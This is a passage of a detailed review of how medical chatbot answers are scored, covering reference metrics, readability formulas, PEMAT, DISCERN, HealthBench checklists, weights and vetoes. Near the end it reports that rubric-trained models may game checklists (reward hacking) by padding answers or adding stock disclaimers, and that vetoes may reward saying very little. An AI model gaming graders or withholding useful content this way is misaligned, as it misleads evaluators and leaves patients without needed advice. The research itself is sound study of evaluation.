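| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-1 was practically useless for judging single answers. The two judges, both models from 2024, did best on the skin and wound questions, but BERTScore ranked between them on LiveQA. A correlation of 0.4 still leaves many answers with the wrong score. On a set of Chinese conversations between doctors and patients, BERTScore (0.36) did better than the judges (about 0.3). Yim and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers. Another likely reason is that the Chinese rater scored consistency with the reference, which is close to what BERTScore measures.

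Giving a model the reference answer may not be enough to make its ratings agree with human ones. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, gave GPT-3.5 the reference answers to questions from biomedical experts. With a basic prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, the same as a scientific version of BERTScore. Extra training on human ratings raised the correlation to 0.43.

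### The case for references

References do help judges, though. Yim and colleagues removed them and gave the judges only the questions and the patients' photographs. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.42 with one reference to 0.18 with none on the skin questions, and from 0.32 to 0.24 on the wound questions. A reference probably makes up for medical knowledge that the judge lacks or doesn't apply.

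References are also reusable. Adding one more system to Soni and Demner-Fushman's study would take another 900 human judgements, while scoring it against the 100 existing answers from clinicians would cost almost nothing. But producing 100 references would initially cost about $15,000 at the rate K-QA's developers estimated.

### The limits of a single reference

The more basic objection is that a question can have several good answers. To measure how much this matters, Yim and colleagues compared one doctor's answer about a wound with two other doctors' answers, as if a system had written the first. They also compared GPT-4o's answers with all three doctors' answers.

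| Score, in English | Doctor's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Human experts | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The experts accepted nearly all of each other's answers and preferred them to GPT-4o's, but none of the automatic scores rated the doctors' answers higher. In Chinese, the experts' scores were 0.98 for the doctors and 0.66 for GPT-4o, while the ROUGE-L scores were 0.23 and 0.50. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and theirs had two. GPT-4o was also rating its own answers. Still, a developer who relied on the automatic scores could conclude that the model had overtaken doctors, even though the experts preferred the doctors' answers.

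Collecting more references helped only some of the time. Going from one reference to three raised GPT-4o's correlation with the experts from 0.32 to 0.38 on the wound questions but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the skin questions. Yim and colleagues suggest that the references for the skin questions varied too much, with several different answers in some cases.

A reference may also be a poor answer to the question. In one LiveQA question, someone who puts peroxide in their ear and flushes it out with warm water asks whether this is harmful. The reference describes how to clean ears and remove wax, including with peroxide drops, but doesn't directly address whether the habit is harmful. A reply that it is usually safe, except with a perforated eardrum, would help this person more but share few words with the reference.

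References also go out of date. If medical advice has changed since 2017, an up-to-date answer will contradict a LiveQA reference and lose marks. *HealMed* describes its references as "expert-verified", but its reviewers checked the translations against the English originals, which doesn't show that the English answers are still good medical advice.

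## Clarity for lay readers: readability formulas, raters and patients themselves

A clinician's reference answer may contain words that a patient doesn't know, and an answer that matches it closely will be just as hard to follow. Suppose a patient asks when to stop taking a painkiller and a chatbot replies, "Discontinue the medication immediately if you experience gastrointestinal bleeding." The reply could do well on all four main criteria because it addresses the question, a guideline would support it, it contains the essential warning, and a doctor might have used the same words. But a patient who doesn't know that black stools can be a sign of this bleeding might keep taking the pills.

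### What the Flesch-Kincaid formula counts

The cheapest way to score clarity is with a readability formula. One of the most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 for US Navy personnel. It estimates the US school grade that a reader needs, using only two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here are the grades for the chatbot's reply and three constructed alternatives:

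| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discontinue the medication immediately if you experience gastrointestinal bleeding." | 9 | 28 | 24.6 |
| "Stop taking the pills at once if you see blood in your stool." | 13 | 14 | 2.2 |
| "Stop taking the pills at once if you notice melaena." | 10 | 14 | 4.8 |
| "Keep taking the pills for now if you see blood in your stool." | 13 | 14 | 2.2 |

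A score of 24.6 does not correspond to any real school grade. The formula suits longer passages, and a few long words can distort the score for a single sentence. Still, it correctly ranks the plain rewrite in the second row as much easier than the original.

The other two rows are more worrying. The third sentence is graded as readable by a ten-year-old, but many adults don't know that melaena is black stool caused by bleeding in the gut. The fourth sentence gives the opposite advice to the plain rewrite but gets the same grade. Reversing the word order or changing a dose from 1000 mg to 4000 mg wouldn't change the grade either. None of the sentences tells the patient whom to call after stopping the pills, and this omission also has no effect on the grade.

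In the antibiotics case, Answer A scores at grade 8.7 and Answer B, which gives the wrong reason for the treatment, at grade 6.6. Answer A's grade also depends heavily on one full stop. Replacing the full stop after "Yes" with a comma would make the whole answer a single sentence and raise its grade to 12.8.

Readability scores also vary somewhat with the software used to calculate them. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, ran the same answers about heart failure through two online calculators and got partly different rankings of the chatbots.

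It is also unclear how much a lower reading grade helps readers. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024), in *The Readability Study*, randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to read about sciatica and knee osteoarthritis at grade 8, 10, 12 or 14. They measured the grades with SMOG, a formula based on the number of words with three or more syllables, because research had found that Flesch-Kincaid can underestimate the grade by two or three levels. To lower the grade, they shortened sentences, replaced long words and added some bullet points, but kept the content and length the same.

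The four groups averaged between 8.9 and 9.1 on a 14-point knowledge test and found the texts about equally easy to read. People with low health literacy scored about two points lower than those with high health literacy, and the simpler versions didn't narrow the gap. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from texts below grade 8, and some US guidance recommends grade 5 or 6 for adults with low health literacy. But it is good evidence that a lower reading grade doesn't prove an answer is clearer.

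### PEMAT and DISCERN

Researchers also use checklists designed for health leaflets. One is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach developed for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and describe in *An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability*. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability, such as whether the text defines medical terms and presents information in a logical order. Another seven cover actionability, such as whether the text "clearly identifies at least one action the user can take" and breaks it into steps.

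Raters mark each item "agree" (1) or "disagree" (0), and some items can be "not applicable". The two scores are separate:

score = items marked "agree" ÷ applicable items × 100

In AHRQ's example, a leaflet that passes 12 understandability items and fails 3, with one not applicable, scores 12/15, or 80%. Raters must judge from a patient's point of view and ignore what they already know about the subject.

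PEMAT covers much of what the formula misses, but it is not fully suited to chatbot answers. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026) had two urologists score five chatbots' answers to ten questions. The median score was 91.7% for understandability and 0% for actionability.

The zero is a real failure for a question such as "Should I be screened for prostate cancer, and when?", where the answer should give a clear next step, but another of the ten questions, "What is the prostate and what does it do?", doesn't call for any action. The urologists marked so many actionability items "not applicable" that the researchers couldn't calculate how well the two agreed. Answer A would fail the item about identifying an action, although the relative only asked whether the antibiotics were necessary.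 Answer B would probably pass because of its unsupported advice to finish the course at home.

The high score for understandability is also doubtful because the raters were urologists, who know every term in an answer about prostate cancer even when they try to read it as a patient would. The answers had a median length of 666 words and a readability score typical of high-school texts.

*DISCERN* (1999) is an instrument for judging written information about treatment choices. It has 15 questions and an overall rating, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. The criteria in the University of Oxford's *Quick reference guide to the DISCERN criteria* include clear aims, named sources, the benefits and risks of treatment, and what would happen without it. Most of these concern a publication's content more than its readability.

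DISCERN fits chatbots less well. Its instructions say to use the whole instrument, apart from the occasional irrelevant question, but a reply to one narrow question can hardly cover everything a leaflet should. Qin and colleagues dropped the items that depend on sources and scored the remaining 12. This is fairer to a chatbot that doesn't show its sources, but the score then doesn't reflect that patients can't check what it tells them.

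Neither instrument measures accuracy, as *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* acknowledges. Qin and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately against a clinical guideline and other evidence. They found at least one false, unsupported or misleading statement in 40 of 432 answers.

### Matching the answer to the patient's question

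A fixed target such as grade 8 treats all patients alike. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions*, instead tried to match each answer's reading level to the question's. They took 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments and sorted them into three levels by Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same two averages as the grade formula but gives easier texts higher scores:

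reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Scores above 69 counted as basic, 30 to 69 as intermediate, and below 30 as higher. Four models answered every question under four prompts:

- The baseline prompt did not mention reading level.
- The "semantic" prompt told the model to infer the level from the question's wording.
- The formula prompt gave the model the formula and told it to estimate the score itself.
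- With the calculator prompt, software worked out the score first and the prompt simply stated the level.

The table shows how well the answers' levels agreed with the questions' levels, measured by a version of kappa that penalises a two-level miss more than a one-level miss.

| Model | Baseline | Semantic | Formula | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
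| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With the semantic prompt, the models mostly wrote at the level they had inferred, but that level rarely matched the formula's. Bulla and colleagues conclude that the models are unreliable at estimating readability. Alternatively, the formula may give the wrong level for many of the questions. A 100-word comment in simple words, averaging 1.3 syllables each, has a reading ease of 87 (basic) if there is a full stop every ten words. Without any full stops, its reading ease falls to −5, and under the calculator prompt the model would be instructed to write at the most difficult level.

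YouTube commenters often skip punctuation, and 26 of the 400 questions scored below zero. The researchers also made this problem more prominent by deliberately oversampling the rare "higher" questions, which made up 28% of the sample but under 5% of the 3,011 comments collected. A model that ignored the missing full stops and answered simply would lose marks for what may have been the better choice.

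Two language-model judges compared each answer with an ophthalmologist's reference to check whether the prompts made answers worse, and a third judge broke ties. Accuracy barely changed for the three large commercial models. With the calculator prompt, accuracy was 98.3% for Gemini 3, 99.8% for GPT 5.2 and 95.8% for Claude, all within 1.3 percentage points of the baseline. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, fell from 90% to 85.5% with the calculator prompt and to 83.8% with the formula prompt. Only the drop with the formula prompt was statistically significant. This model was also less accurate on simply worded questions, so people who write simply could get the plainest but least accurate answers.

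The judges agreed with the ophthalmologist fairly well on accuracy (kappa = 0.79) but less well on completeness (0.44). The answers' reading level changed a lot between prompts, but their BERTScores changed by only about 0.01, so a developer who tracked only closeness to a reference would hardly have noticed the difference.

### Asking the same question in another style

Rahman and Lybarger (2025), in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, varied the question instead. GPT-4o rewrote 350 patients' questions in eight styles: four school levels from elementary to graduate, formal and informal, and layperson and expert. Ten models answered the originals and the rewrites. GPT-4o then scored the answers on correctness, completeness, coherence and "linguistic adaptability" (how well the answer's tone and style suit the question's). The table gives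 the scores of one of the best models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how they changed.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama3-70B | Original | Elementary | Layperson | Graduate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Linguistic adaptability | 0.63 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

The models did worse on nearly every rewrite, and the formal and specialised styles caused the largest drops. But the simple rewrites may also have removed medical details. In the researchers' example, a 364-word message says a woman's foot was severed and reattached, leaving one leg shorter and her pelvis tilted. The 96-word elementary version says she "hurt her foot and leg". The judge still compared the new answer with the expert's reply to the full message. Human annotators judged that only 0.8% of a sample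 of rewrites failed to preserve the meaning, though this example suggests they were lenient.

The scores are also unreliable. Agreement (kappa) was 0.39 between pairs of medical students and 0.33 between the students and GPT-4o. Matching a patient's style is also not always the right goal, since a patient who copies "vitreous detachment" from a letter may need the term explained.

### Who should rate clarity?

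Language-model judges tend to give language models high marks for clarity. In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), eight models explained hospital discharge plans to simulated patients, and a judge gave every GPT-5 model at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity. But when the patients were questioned about their plans, those taught by the best model scored only 0.72 out of 1. These scores are indirect evidence about clarity, because the patients were also played by a language model and lost marks for anything the explanation had left out. Physicians who rated the conversations agreed on the general level of quality but could not reliably rank the conversations, particularly for clarity.

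Lay readers can better judge whether they can follow an answer. In a 2026 survey, 62 adults imagined that a friend had prostate cancer and rated unlabelled answers from physicians, ChatGPT and Claude. They rated the chatbots' answers higher on all five dimensions: clarity, usefulness, level of detail, trustworthiness and apparent evidence. The chatbots averaged 4.16 out of 5 overall and the physicians 3.62. The gap was smallest for clarity (0.26 points) and largest for evidence (0.64).

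The clarity ratings and comments are useful. One participant complained that an answer hadn't defined the abbreviation "HDR", which an oncologist might not have noticed. The ratings for evidence are much less useful, because participants seem to have trusted numbers and detailed explanations they had no way to check. The researchers didn't check the answers' accuracy either, so a made-up survival rate could raise the score as much as a real one.

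Safety needs to be checked separately from clarity, as research on radiology reports shows. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 38 studies. Patients and other lay readers gave the original reports an average of 2.16 out of 5 for understanding and the simplified ones 4.04. But clinicians found errors in 7.2% of the simplified reports, which a patient reading only that version would have no reason to suspect. In the two studies that counted clinically significant errors, the rate was 0.9%.

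### What people understood and did

Finding a text clear is also different from understanding it. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports that simplified texts raised people's perceived understanding, but it did not test their knowledge. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, found that patients understood an AI-simplified report better than the radiologist's original. Rewriting a report "in simple terms" can include explaining it, which may be why it helped these patients, while shorter words and sentences alone had no effect in Mac and colleagues' trial.

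*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what people decided after talking to a chatbot. In the study, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and said which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

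When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so 66% to 73% of the time, partly because participants left out symptoms. But fewer than 34.5% of these participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a lower share than in the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

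In roughly half of the conversations where a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't list one. The models are now old, and people with real symptoms might pay more attention. Unclear wording is only one possible cause, and simpler wording would not have helped participants judge which suggestion to take seriously. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly any better than chance at picking the right ones.

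### Completeness against brevity

Adding another possible condition or warning can make an answer more complete but harder to use. Plain language also often makes an answer longer. The plain rewrite of the bleeding advice has 13 words and the original has 9, and Alabed and colleagues list added length among the drawbacks of simplified radiology reports. But cutting text has drawbacks too. All four models tested by Bulla and colleagues scored slightly lower on completeness with the calculator prompt than at baseline, and participants in the prostate cancer survey often called the physicians' answers too brief. Length can also influence ratings by physicians and language models, so a high rating for a long answer doesn't prove that patients need all of it.

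Putting the most urgent point first can ease this conflict. An answer to the pregnant woman with itchy hands and feet could cover all six points of the reference but leave "go to hospital today" until the end, after the advice about moisturiser and baths. She might stop reading before she got there. Moving that sentence to the top would leave the answer's completeness, groundedness and Flesch-Kincaid grade unchanged, so to reward the better version, a rubric needs an item for whether the most urgent step comes first. PEMAT's closest item is about logical sequence, and an answer that put moisturiser first and hospital last could pass it.

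## From criteria to a score: rating scales, checklists, weights and vetoes

A developer who adds a rubric item on whether the answer puts the most urgent step first must also decide how raters should mark it and how much it counts. These decisions can change which of two answers scores higher, even if the raters agree on what the answers contain.

### Three formats for one question

In an example that DeLucia and colleagues took from HealthBench, someone asks "which postpartum depression meds can i buy". Suppose a chatbot replies that there are many options, that she should talk to her GP or midwife, and that treatment may be self-help, talking therapy or antidepressants, depending on how severe her symptoms are. Here is how the reply might score in three formats:

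| Format | What the rater receives | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | "Rate this answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)" | Anything from 2 to 4 |
| Scale with described levels | 1 = omits an emergency warning sign; 3 = doesn't explain what to do if symptoms get worse; 5 = no harmful omission | 1 |
| Checklist for this question | Four yes-or-no items | 2 out of 4 |

On the general scale, one rater might give the reply a 4 because the advice is sound, and another a 2 because it never says what she can buy. The developer can't tell from either number what to fix. With the described levels, scores depend less on the rater's preferences. The reply gets a 1 because it doesn't mention thoughts of harming herself or the baby, but the rater needs enough medical knowledge to notice the omission.

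The checklist might look like this:

- Says that antidepressants need a prescription (no)
- Advises her to talk to a doctor or midwife (yes)
- Mentions treatments other than medication (yes)
- Tells her to get urgent help if she thinks about harming herself or the baby (no)

Now the developer can see exactly what is missing. But someone has to write a new list for every question, and a simple count gives missing emergency advice the same weight as a missing mention of talking therapy.

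### Google's yes-or-no rubrics

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), Google researchers replaced rating scales with many narrow yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics. The answers they scored were about diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and drew on users' own health data. Raters agreed with each other significantly more than when they used the scales, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is high when scores differ more between answers than between raters. Part of the improvement may come from having more items, since a rater's mistakes on single items tend to cancel out.

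The full list took people too long to complete, so an adaptive version keeps only the items relevant to each case. Gemini classifies each item separately as relevant or not, based on the question and answer. The adaptive version took less than half as long as the full list and less time than the original scales, and agreement stayed high.

Gemini's choices of items matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Metwally and McDuff consider that good enough, because the scores followed the same trends as when experts chose the items. This is less reassuring when scoring a single answer. Gemini is given the answer when it chooses the items, so it could drop an item about a danger because the answer never mentions that danger.

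The researchers also tested whether the rubrics could detect a known drop in quality. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions once with their full data and once without key test results. An automated rater using the yes-or-no items consistently scored the second set lower. With the rating scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

### HealthBench's points

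HealthBench adds weights to the checklist. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ClinConsensus*). Language models generated most of the conversations. According to *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), only 14% of the criteria can be reused in other conversations.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe something the answer should do, and negative ones describe something it shouldn't. A language-model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, though physicians themselves sometimes disagree about this. Then:

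score = points for all the criteria the answer meets, including negative ones ÷ all the positive points available

An answer that meets enough negative criteria can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's official procedure, keeps these negative scores, averages all conversations with equal weight, and raises the average to 0 if it is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. If a model scores 0.8 in one conversation and −0.6 in another, its average is 0.1 by the first method and 0.4 by the second. Under the second method, a very dangerous answer scores no lower than a blank one.

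The positive weights may matter less than expected. DeLucia and colleagues gave every positive criterion for completeness the same weight, because the original HealthBench paper didn't explain how the physicians were supposed to assign points. The resulting scores correlated at 0.993 with the weighted ones. But they left out the negative criteria, so this finding doesn't cover penalties.

Current models are far from full marks. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports models' scores on 610 mental health conversations, averaged over three judges. Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 0.627, and the next four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were within 0.02 of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 0.176.

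### What one dangerous statement costs

Suppose an adult with flu asks how to treat it at home. The criteria and the two answers below are invented, and the last criterion has the largest penalty that HealthBench allows.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +9 | Met | Met |
| Suggests a suitable medicine for the fever | +6 | Met | Met |
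| Advises rest and fluids | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Says how long flu usually lasts | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that antibiotics don't treat flu | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Says to take 4,000 mg of paracetamol at one time | −10 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **20/30, or 0.67** | **15/30, or 0.50** |

The long answer recommends four times the maximum single dose but still scores higher than the short, safe one. It loses 10 points for the overdose but gains 15 points from the last three positive criteria that the short answer doesn't get. The penalty also becomes a smaller share of the total as positive criteria are added. It equals a third of the 30 positive points available here, and would equal a sixth of 60. Physicians could reduce this problem by writing several negative criteria for the same danger, but they would have to anticipate the danger.

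*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the penalties into credit for avoiding bad behaviour, so all the points are positive. The long answer then gets 30/40, or 0.75, and the short one 25/40, or 0.63. Both scores are higher, but the order is the same. An empty answer would get 0.25 because it recommends nothing dangerous.

### A minimum number of criteria

Zheng and colleagues object to averages for a different reason: an answer can earn scattered points while missing the substance of the case. Across 11 models, answers met 60.2% of generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of criteria about the clinical content of the case.

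*ClinConsensus* has 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, and its main score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. For ten or more, the credit is (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, so an answer that meets 20 gets 11/21, or 52%. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9% by this method.

Most of GPT-5.2's gap comes from the formula itself, although Zheng and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that many answers earn isolated points without reaching the minimum. If every answer had met exactly 52.1% of the criteria, well above the minimum, the model would still have scored 31.6%.

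Ten was chosen because it is roughly the average number of criteria that physicians' own answers met when other physicians graded them. A checklist on which doctors score 34% probably includes much that a doctor wouldn't think worth saying, so a model can outscore doctors partly by saying more. The minimum also doesn't help with the flu example, since the long answer would easily meet it.

### Separating errors from omissions

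On a yes-or-no item, an answer that omits a fact gets the same "no" as one that gets it wrong. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The score is the average over all criteria.

Suppose the criteria for the antibiotics case are the four statements from the K-QA example. Answer A conveys three and omits one, while Answer B contradicts one and omits the other three.

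| | Yes or no | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3/4, or 0.75 | 3/4, or 0.75 |
| Answer B | 0 | −1/4, or −0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The third label puts Answer B below "I don't know", which seems right. But correct points can still offset errors. As Zhu and colleagues point out, an answer with two correct points and one wrong one gets 1/3, the same as an answer with one correct point and two missing. The label also doesn't record how serious an error is.

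Gringras separates the two kinds of failure further, scoring harm from omissions from 0 to 4 and harm from wrong statements from 0 to 3. Separate scores avoid having to decide how many omissions equal one error, but they leave no single number for ranking systems.

### Checklists written by models

Models can write checklists much more cheaply than physicians. But in tests by DeLucia and colleagues, judges using checklists they had written themselves did no better than chance, so how a model writes the checklist evidently matters.

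Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, split the work among several prompts to the same model, Llama 3.3-70B:

1. The model turns the patient's question into search queries, and software retrieves text from trusted medical sites.
2. The model condenses this text and breaks it into single facts, including warning signs and reasons to avoid a treatment.
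3. Separately, it works out what the patient wants and what relevant information is missing.
4. It writes criteria with weights from −10 to +10.
5. It checks the criteria against the facts, fills gaps and removes anything unsupported.

For 254 HealthBench conversations, the resulting checklists covered 50.2% of what the physicians had asked for. Checklists that GPT-4o wrote in one step covered 40.8%, and a generic rubric covered 4.2%. Leaving out step 3 reduced coverage by 14.6 percentage points, while not breaking the text into facts reduced it by only 0.4. The physicians' criteria apparently depend heavily on the patient's situation as well as on medical facts. The process takes about 43 seconds per question.

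Chen and colleagues also gave a judge pairs of answers that differed only in one critical medical fact. The judge preferred the correct answer in 18.5% of pairs with no rubric, 30.4% with GPT-4o's checklists and 38.2% with the new ones. With the new checklists, it called the remaining 61.8% ties, so usually either even the best checklist lacked the item that would have exposed the error or the judge misapplied it.

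Zhu and colleagues try to filter out bad criteria by consensus. Three models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria, and a fourth keeps only those that all three proposed. Two medical experts rated 99.3% of the final criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. The comparison covered only 17 questions, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude useful criteria. Criteria about rare but dangerous possibilities, such as cholestasis as the cause of a pregnant woman's itching, seem easy to lose this way, because only one of the three models might propose them.

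A cheaper option is to reuse criteria that physicians have already written. For *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) took the HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data, used software to group those with similar meanings, and had experts refine the groups. This left 29 general criteria, such as not inventing facts that the available evidence doesn't support. A model then selects the ones that apply to each question.

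### Rewriting and training with checklists

Developers can use a checklist to improve answers as well as score them. Chen and colleagues had one model compare an answer with the checklist and list edits, which a small model then made. They then scored the answers from 0 to 100 against the physicians' criteria.

| Guide for the rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None, the model criticises the answer unaided | 59.0 | 64.4 |
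| GPT-4o's checklist | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' checklist | 59.0 | 68.2 |
| The physicians' own criteria | 58.9 | 74.1 |

The new checklists added 9.2 points, but more than half of that gain was possible without any checklist. The 15.2 points in the last row are an upper limit because the editing model was given the same criteria the judge used for the final score.

Checklists can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on their 29 reusable criteria did about as well on HealthBench's health data tasks as models trained on the physicians' criteria for each conversation. The models trained on the reusable criteria also did best on a separate Chinese benchmark. That result is better evidence because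 the reusable criteria came from HealthBench.

Selecting the relevant criteria made a large difference. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.345 on the health data tasks with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29. GPT-5, which Yang and colleagues didn't train, also did better, scoring 0.597 with the selected criteria in its prompt and 0.486 with all of them.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their results show both the gains and the side effects:

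| Version | Difficult HealthBench conversations | Questions about research papers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 76.4 | 87.3 |
| Consensus checklist, yes or no | 32.7 | 64.8 | 45.3 |
| Consensus checklist, three labels | 36.4 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| Three labels, with direct comparisons to break ties | 39.0 | 71.8 | 74.7 |

The HealthBench score rose sixfold. But with the checklist alone, the model's score for following instructions fell by nearly half, and the tie-breaking comparisons recovered only part of the loss. Anyone who looked only at HealthBench would have missed this. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

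They also suspect that yes-or-no scoring led the model to game the checklist (reward hacking). A longer answer can meet more criteria, and false additions don't lower the score unless another criterion penalizes them. As evidence, they note that the yes-or-no version earned higher rewards in training but did worse on medical tests. The rewards aren't really comparable, because the three-label method subtracts points for errors and so gives the same answers lower scores. The test results are more convincing, as is the fact that their final model wrote the shortest answers.

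Yang and colleagues point out that shorter answers don't rule out gaming. A model could learn stock phrases, overuse disclaimers, or concentrate on whatever a judge can easily detect. A chatbot trained this way might end every reply with "see a doctor if your symptoms get worse", which would satisfy many checklists without telling a patient with a blistering rash which symptoms to watch for. Yang and colleagues recommend testing with independent criteria, reading samples for formulaic wording, and changing the rubric from time to time.

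### Averages and vetoes

Every method so far lets good points make up for bad ones. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, argues against scoring answers to cancer patients' questions about diet this way, because advice about fasting, supplements or restrictive diets can directly endanger someone already losing weight and muscle. The proposed framework has five dimensions: scientific and clinical appropriateness, safety, communication, transparency, and the robustness of the system. A high score on one cannot compensate for a low score on another, and "critical safety flags" work as vetoes. Nobody has yet validated the framework with real answers.

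Other researchers have turned the same idea into formulas:

- In *GAPS* (2025), one critical error sets the whole score to 0.
- In *InvisibleBench* (2025), which covers AI for caregivers, certain failures override all the numerical scores.
- In one protocol from *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), the final score is the average of three judges' scores, unless the safety judge's score is at or below a threshold, in which case that score stands alone. With scores of 5, 5 and 1 for safety, the average would be 3.7, but a threshold of 2 would make the final score 1.

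The flu example supports using a veto, because telling a patient how long flu lasts doesn't make up for leading them to take 4,000 mg of paracetamol at once.

The main argument for averaging is that, with a veto, one mistake by the judge can decide an answer's whole score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would veto 45 dangerous answers and about 48 safe ones, so more than half of the vetoed answers would be safe. Real detectors can also miss many violations. In *ProMedical* (2026), one medical model caught only about half of the serious violations, although the best detector had an F1 of 89%. An average changes less when the judge gets one item wrong, and it still separates a mediocre answer from a good one.

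Vetoes can also encourage unhelpful caution. If only harmful statements trigger them, a chatbot is safest saying very little. The advice to use moisturiser for itching in late pregnancy contains no dangerous statement, so it would pass such a veto even though what it leaves out could be fatal for the baby.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of the other criteria in its rubric, and records critical failures separately from the weighted total. A developer can then use the total to compare two versions of a chatbot and have clinicians read every answer flagged with a critical failure. This seems the most sensible arrangement while judges are still unreliable, because a false alarm takes up some of a clinician's time but doesn't distort the score.

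### Scoring Answers A and B both ways

Here are plausible grades from 1 to 5 for the two answers about antibiotics:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Groundedness | 5 | 2 |
| Completeness | 4 | 1 |
| Closeness to the reference | 5 | 1 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **2.6** |
| **Average with two more criteria, tone and grammar (5 each)** | **4.9** | **3.3** |
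| **Same, with a veto for contradicting the record** | **4.9** | **1** |

With a pass mark of 3, Answer B fails on the original five criteria, but the same answer passes once the rubric includes tone and grammar. Under the veto, it fails no matter how many criteria the developer adds.

The result still depends on what triggers the veto. If the rule covered only statements likely to cause physical harm, a clinician would have to decide whether Answer B's false explanation or its unsupported instruction to finish the course at home was serious enough to trigger it. If the rule also covered failing to say when to seek further care, Answer A could fail too.

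## How far clinicians agree when they apply a rubric

Two clinicians could disagree about whether Answer B deserves a veto. One might think its false explanation does little harm because the mother has already improved, while the other might object that it keeps her family from learning about the pneumonia. Such disagreements also affect automated scoring, because developers test a language-model judge by comparing its scores with clinicians' scores, and the judge can't match both clinicians when their scores differ.

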